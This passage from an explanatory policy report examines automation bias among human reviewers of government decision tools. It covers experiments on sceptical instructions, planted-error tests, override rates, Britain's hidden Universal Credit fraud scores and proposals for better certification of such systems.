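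All participants read that the AI was very good but could make mistakes. One group also read that people can often spot these mistakes, and that participants should stay cautious and decide for themselves when to rely on the AI. Peters and Scharlau measured how much the advice changed each group's ability to tell the two kinds of image apart (sensitivity, or *d′*).

| Change in *d′* with AI advice | Neutral instruction | Sceptical instruction |
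|---|---|---|
| All advice | +0.89 | +0.85 |
| When the advice was right | +1.5 | +1.4 |
| When the advice was wrong | −0.68 | −0.64 |

The sceptical group did slightly worse overall, but the difference is too small to show that the instruction was harmful, and the results varied between the four versions of the experiment. There is also no sign of a useful benefit. The instruction made people gain less from good advice and barely protected them from bad advice.

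Participants gave the same answer as the AI in 45% of the cases where it was wrong. That figure overstates the AI's influence, because people with the group's average sensitivity would get about a third of the images wrong without any advice.

A much larger experiment, *Bias in the Loop* (2025), had 2,784 people check AI suggestions in a data-labelling task. Those who were already sceptical of AI caught more errors than those who favoured automation. Sceptics may be more careful people, and one paragraph of instructions is unlikely to make others like them. This is a problem if providers try to meet Article 14 of the AI Act with a warning about automation bias.

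### Deciding first and learning from mistakes

Green considers it promising to have reviewers make a preliminary decision before seeing the tool's output, and cites experiments in which this helped. The EDPS recommends it for work that isn't urgent. But it is not enough by itself. Everyone in the game show experiment guessed before seeing the AI's answer, and the weakest AI still misled participants who didn't know it was right only 20% of the time.

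Recording a first decision, before staff see the tool's output, lets an agency see how often they abandon a right answer for a wrong one. But it takes time, and an agency that bought software to save time may not want its staff to work through every case unaided. It could still measure the problem by asking for a first decision in a random 5% of cases. This method works badly when staff only see cases that the tool has flagged, because they know about the flag before they open the file.

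The EDPS also recommends training reviewers on real examples of the system's failures and cites research in which exposure to failures reduced automation bias. In the flight simulator experiments, training about errors reduced commission errors but not omission errors.

People may learn little from a tool's errors if they don't find out about them. In Peters and Scharlau's experiment, participants worked through 72 images while the advice got worse, apparently without learning which advice was wrong. Their average sensitivity was 2.0 both before and after this stage. Training should therefore show reviewers the right answer and, ideally, a clue in the file that would have led them to it.

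### Planting known errors

To keep airport screeners alert when real threats are rare, software called Threat Image Projection occasionally adds a picture of a weapon or other threat to an X-ray of a bag, then shows the screener whether they caught it. The European Data Protection Supervisor (EDPS) suggests similar tests for people who oversee automated decisions.

A benefits agency could take old claims with known outcomes, attach false fraud flags to some, and mix these old claims into investigators' work. The share of false flags that investigators accept would give the agency a direct measure of over-reliance, which agencies almost never have. The agency would need to remove the planted cases before anyone stopped a payment.

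Estimates for individual reviewers would be imprecise. If a reviewer accepts 20 of 50 planted errors, the estimated miss rate is 40%, with a margin of error of about 14 percentage points. An office-wide estimate based on 400 planted errors would have a margin of about five points. Planted errors could also make staff reject too many correct outputs, so the agency would have to measure that too.

### Counting overrides

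The EDPS recommends that auditors check how heavily reviewers depend on a system, and cites the 95% acceptance rate for VioGén. According to Green, some regulators also warn that a decision may count as fully automated if reviewers agree with the system too often. Overrides are much easier to count than mistakes, but reviewers could easily meet a target for overrides without making better decisions.

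In a hypothetical example, a tool gets 100 of 1,000 yes-or-no outputs wrong, and two reviewers each override 100 outputs. One reviewer is careful and overrides 80 wrong outputs and 20 right ones, while the other overrides 100 at random.

| | Careful reviewer | Random reviewer | No overrides |
|---|---|---|---|
| Override rate | 10% | 10% | 0% |
| Wrong outputs followed | 20 | 90 | 100 |
| Right outputs rejected | 20 | 90 | 0 |
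| Final errors | 40 | 180 | 100 |

An auditor who only counted overrides could not tell the two reviewers apart, although one makes more than four times as many errors as the other. To tell them apart, someone has to re-examine a random sample of both accepted and overridden outputs. A very low override rate is still a reason to investigate, especially if the agency believes the tool is often wrong.

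### Making agreement take as much effort as disagreement

Many agencies ask for an explanation only when an official overrides the tool. This helps them learn why officials disagree with it, but it also makes agreeing easier than overriding. In *Bias in the Loop*, some participants had to correct any AI error they flagged. They became less engaged and accepted more wrong suggestions than participants who didn't have to.

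Pressure from managers can have a similar effect. Polish job centres used an algorithm to sort unemployed people into three groups, and advisers could override it. According to the EDPS, heavy workloads made overrides difficult, and some local managers discouraged or even banned them because they feared scrutiny from above.

Agencies could ask reviewers to give a reason whether they accept or reject the tool's output. *Bias in the Loop* did not test this, and reviewers could easily paste "agree with score" into every file. A better version would ask them to name one piece of evidence, other than the tool's output, that supports the decision. This fits the finding that students made fewer errors when they had to answer for their accuracy. Agencies could limit the extra work by asking for evidence only in a random sample of cases, or only when a decision could deprive someone of income or liberty.

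### Britain's hidden fraud scores

Britain's Department for Work and Pensions (DWP) already withholds a model's risk ratings from some reviewers. People who claim Universal Credit, the country's main working-age benefit, can ask for an advance before their first payment. A machine learning model picks out possibly fraudulent requests and refers them to a member of staff, who decides whether to pay. According to the department's transparency record, *Universal Credit Advances Model*, this person gets no risk rating and does not know that the model made the referral. The department also mixes randomly selected requests into the referrals as a control group.

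A certificate for this model could hardly make reviewers careless, because they don't know which cases it referred. The random cases also give the department a better comparison than Toeslagen had. Staff found fraud about three times as often in the model's referrals as in the random cases. Most referrals could still be wrong. If 5% of the random cases were fraudulent, 15% of the model's referrals would be, and the other 85% would come from honest people who needed money. The median extra wait is one day for people whose requests staff approve.

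DWP's fairness assessment, *Universal Credit Advances Model* (2025), found that the model was more likely to refer people who were not UK nationals, although staff rejected their referred requests no more often than those of UK nationals. For some age groups, the model made more referrals but a smaller share were correct. The department decided to retrain the model and keep using it in the meantime, partly because a human always makes the decision, which it called the "ultimate safeguard". This is close to the reasoning that Green criticises, though the hidden scores make the safeguard stronger here than in most of his examples.

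The Independent Monitoring Authority (IMA), which protects the rights of EU citizens in Britain, also examined the model. The IMA (2026) was satisfied that nationality "or similar" is not a risk factor, but cannot publish the details because they are classified. This finding is consistent with the department's figures, since a model can refer more foreign nationals without using nationality. But an official who read only the IMA's conclusion could easily think no disparity existed.

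The department is now extending AI to a different kind of check. On 19 November, IBTimes UK's *DWP Tests AI To Select Universal Credit Reviews* (2026) reported that the department was testing a model that identifies existing claims for review, with staff making all the decisions. In December 2024, a minister said that the department did not use algorithmic risk scores to choose these reviews, according to Parallel Parliament's *Universal Credit* (2024).

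In October 2026, an MP asked how many claims AI models had referred for investigation and how many of those referrals proved correct. The reply, in UK Parliament's *Social Security Benefits* (2026), was that the department does not use AI to refer claims "directly for fraud investigation". This statement is consistent with the new test, whose reviews check whether claims are correct and are not fraud investigations. But the reply gave none of the figures the MP requested, and outsiders would need such figures to judge the new model. If the department also hides the model's role from reviewers and includes randomly chosen claims, it could find out whether the model is better than chance without relying on staff who already expect to find a mistake.

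### What a better certificate would include

These findings suggest four changes to certificates. Researchers have tested parts of some of these changes, but not on officials who use a certified government system.

| Change | Closest evidence | Status |
|---|---|---|
| State what the certifier tested and the error rate for local cases | People relied less on a poor AI once they knew its accuracy | Partly tested, on the public |
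| Test officials and the tool together | Amsterdam compared its model with caseworkers | Proposed by Green and others |
| Set an expiry date | None of the experiments covers this | Proposed |
| Report failures to reviewers | Trust followed performance once people had used an AI that identified bacteria | Indirect evidence |

A national certifier can't know the error rate in every office, but it could require each office to measure its own. If about 10% of outputs are wrong, an office that checks 400 outputs chosen at random can estimate the rate to within about three percentage points. The certificate could then list the certifier's result next to the office's, and the uses that neither test covered.

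Testing people and the tool together matters because people can make poor decisions with a good tool. Suppose a tool is wrong 10% of the time, and officials who use it are wrong 14% of the time because they reject too many good outputs. A certificate of 90% accuracy would then overstate the accuracy of the officials' decisions, which is 86%. In *Bias in the Loop*, an article on fraud detection with the same title as the labelling experiment, Ugale (2026) argues that pilots and audits should examine how staff use AI as well as whether the model is accurate. The EDPS guidance proposes publishing the results of such tests.

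The certifier could also show the certificate to a random half of the officials in the test. If those officials followed more of the planted errors than the others did, the certificate would be causing over-reliance, and the certifier could reword it before release. Detecting a rise from 40% to 50% in the share of errors followed would take about 400 planted errors in each group, or somewhat more because decisions by the same official tend to be alike. Using an AI as the reviewer might not avoid the problem, since *Trusting the Tool* (Liu and Gao, 2026) found that language models checking computer code were misled more by a tool's false assurances than by its false alarms.

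An expiry date on a certificate would force someone to re-examine the tool when the population or the software has changed. It should not be the only trigger for review, because an agency can change a match threshold or a recommendation overnight, as US immigration authorities did. Officials might also read "valid until 2029" as a promise that the tool will work until then, so the certificate should lapse as soon as its conditions no longer hold.

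Reports of failures would give officials some of the experience that participants in the bacteria experiment got by using the system. The reports should come from random checks, because many people who receive a wrong decision never appeal. They should also include how often the tool was right. Otherwise one dramatic failure could make benefits staff too suspicious of a tool that is usually correct, just as one released defendant's arrest for a violent crime made some bail judges stricter with other defendants.
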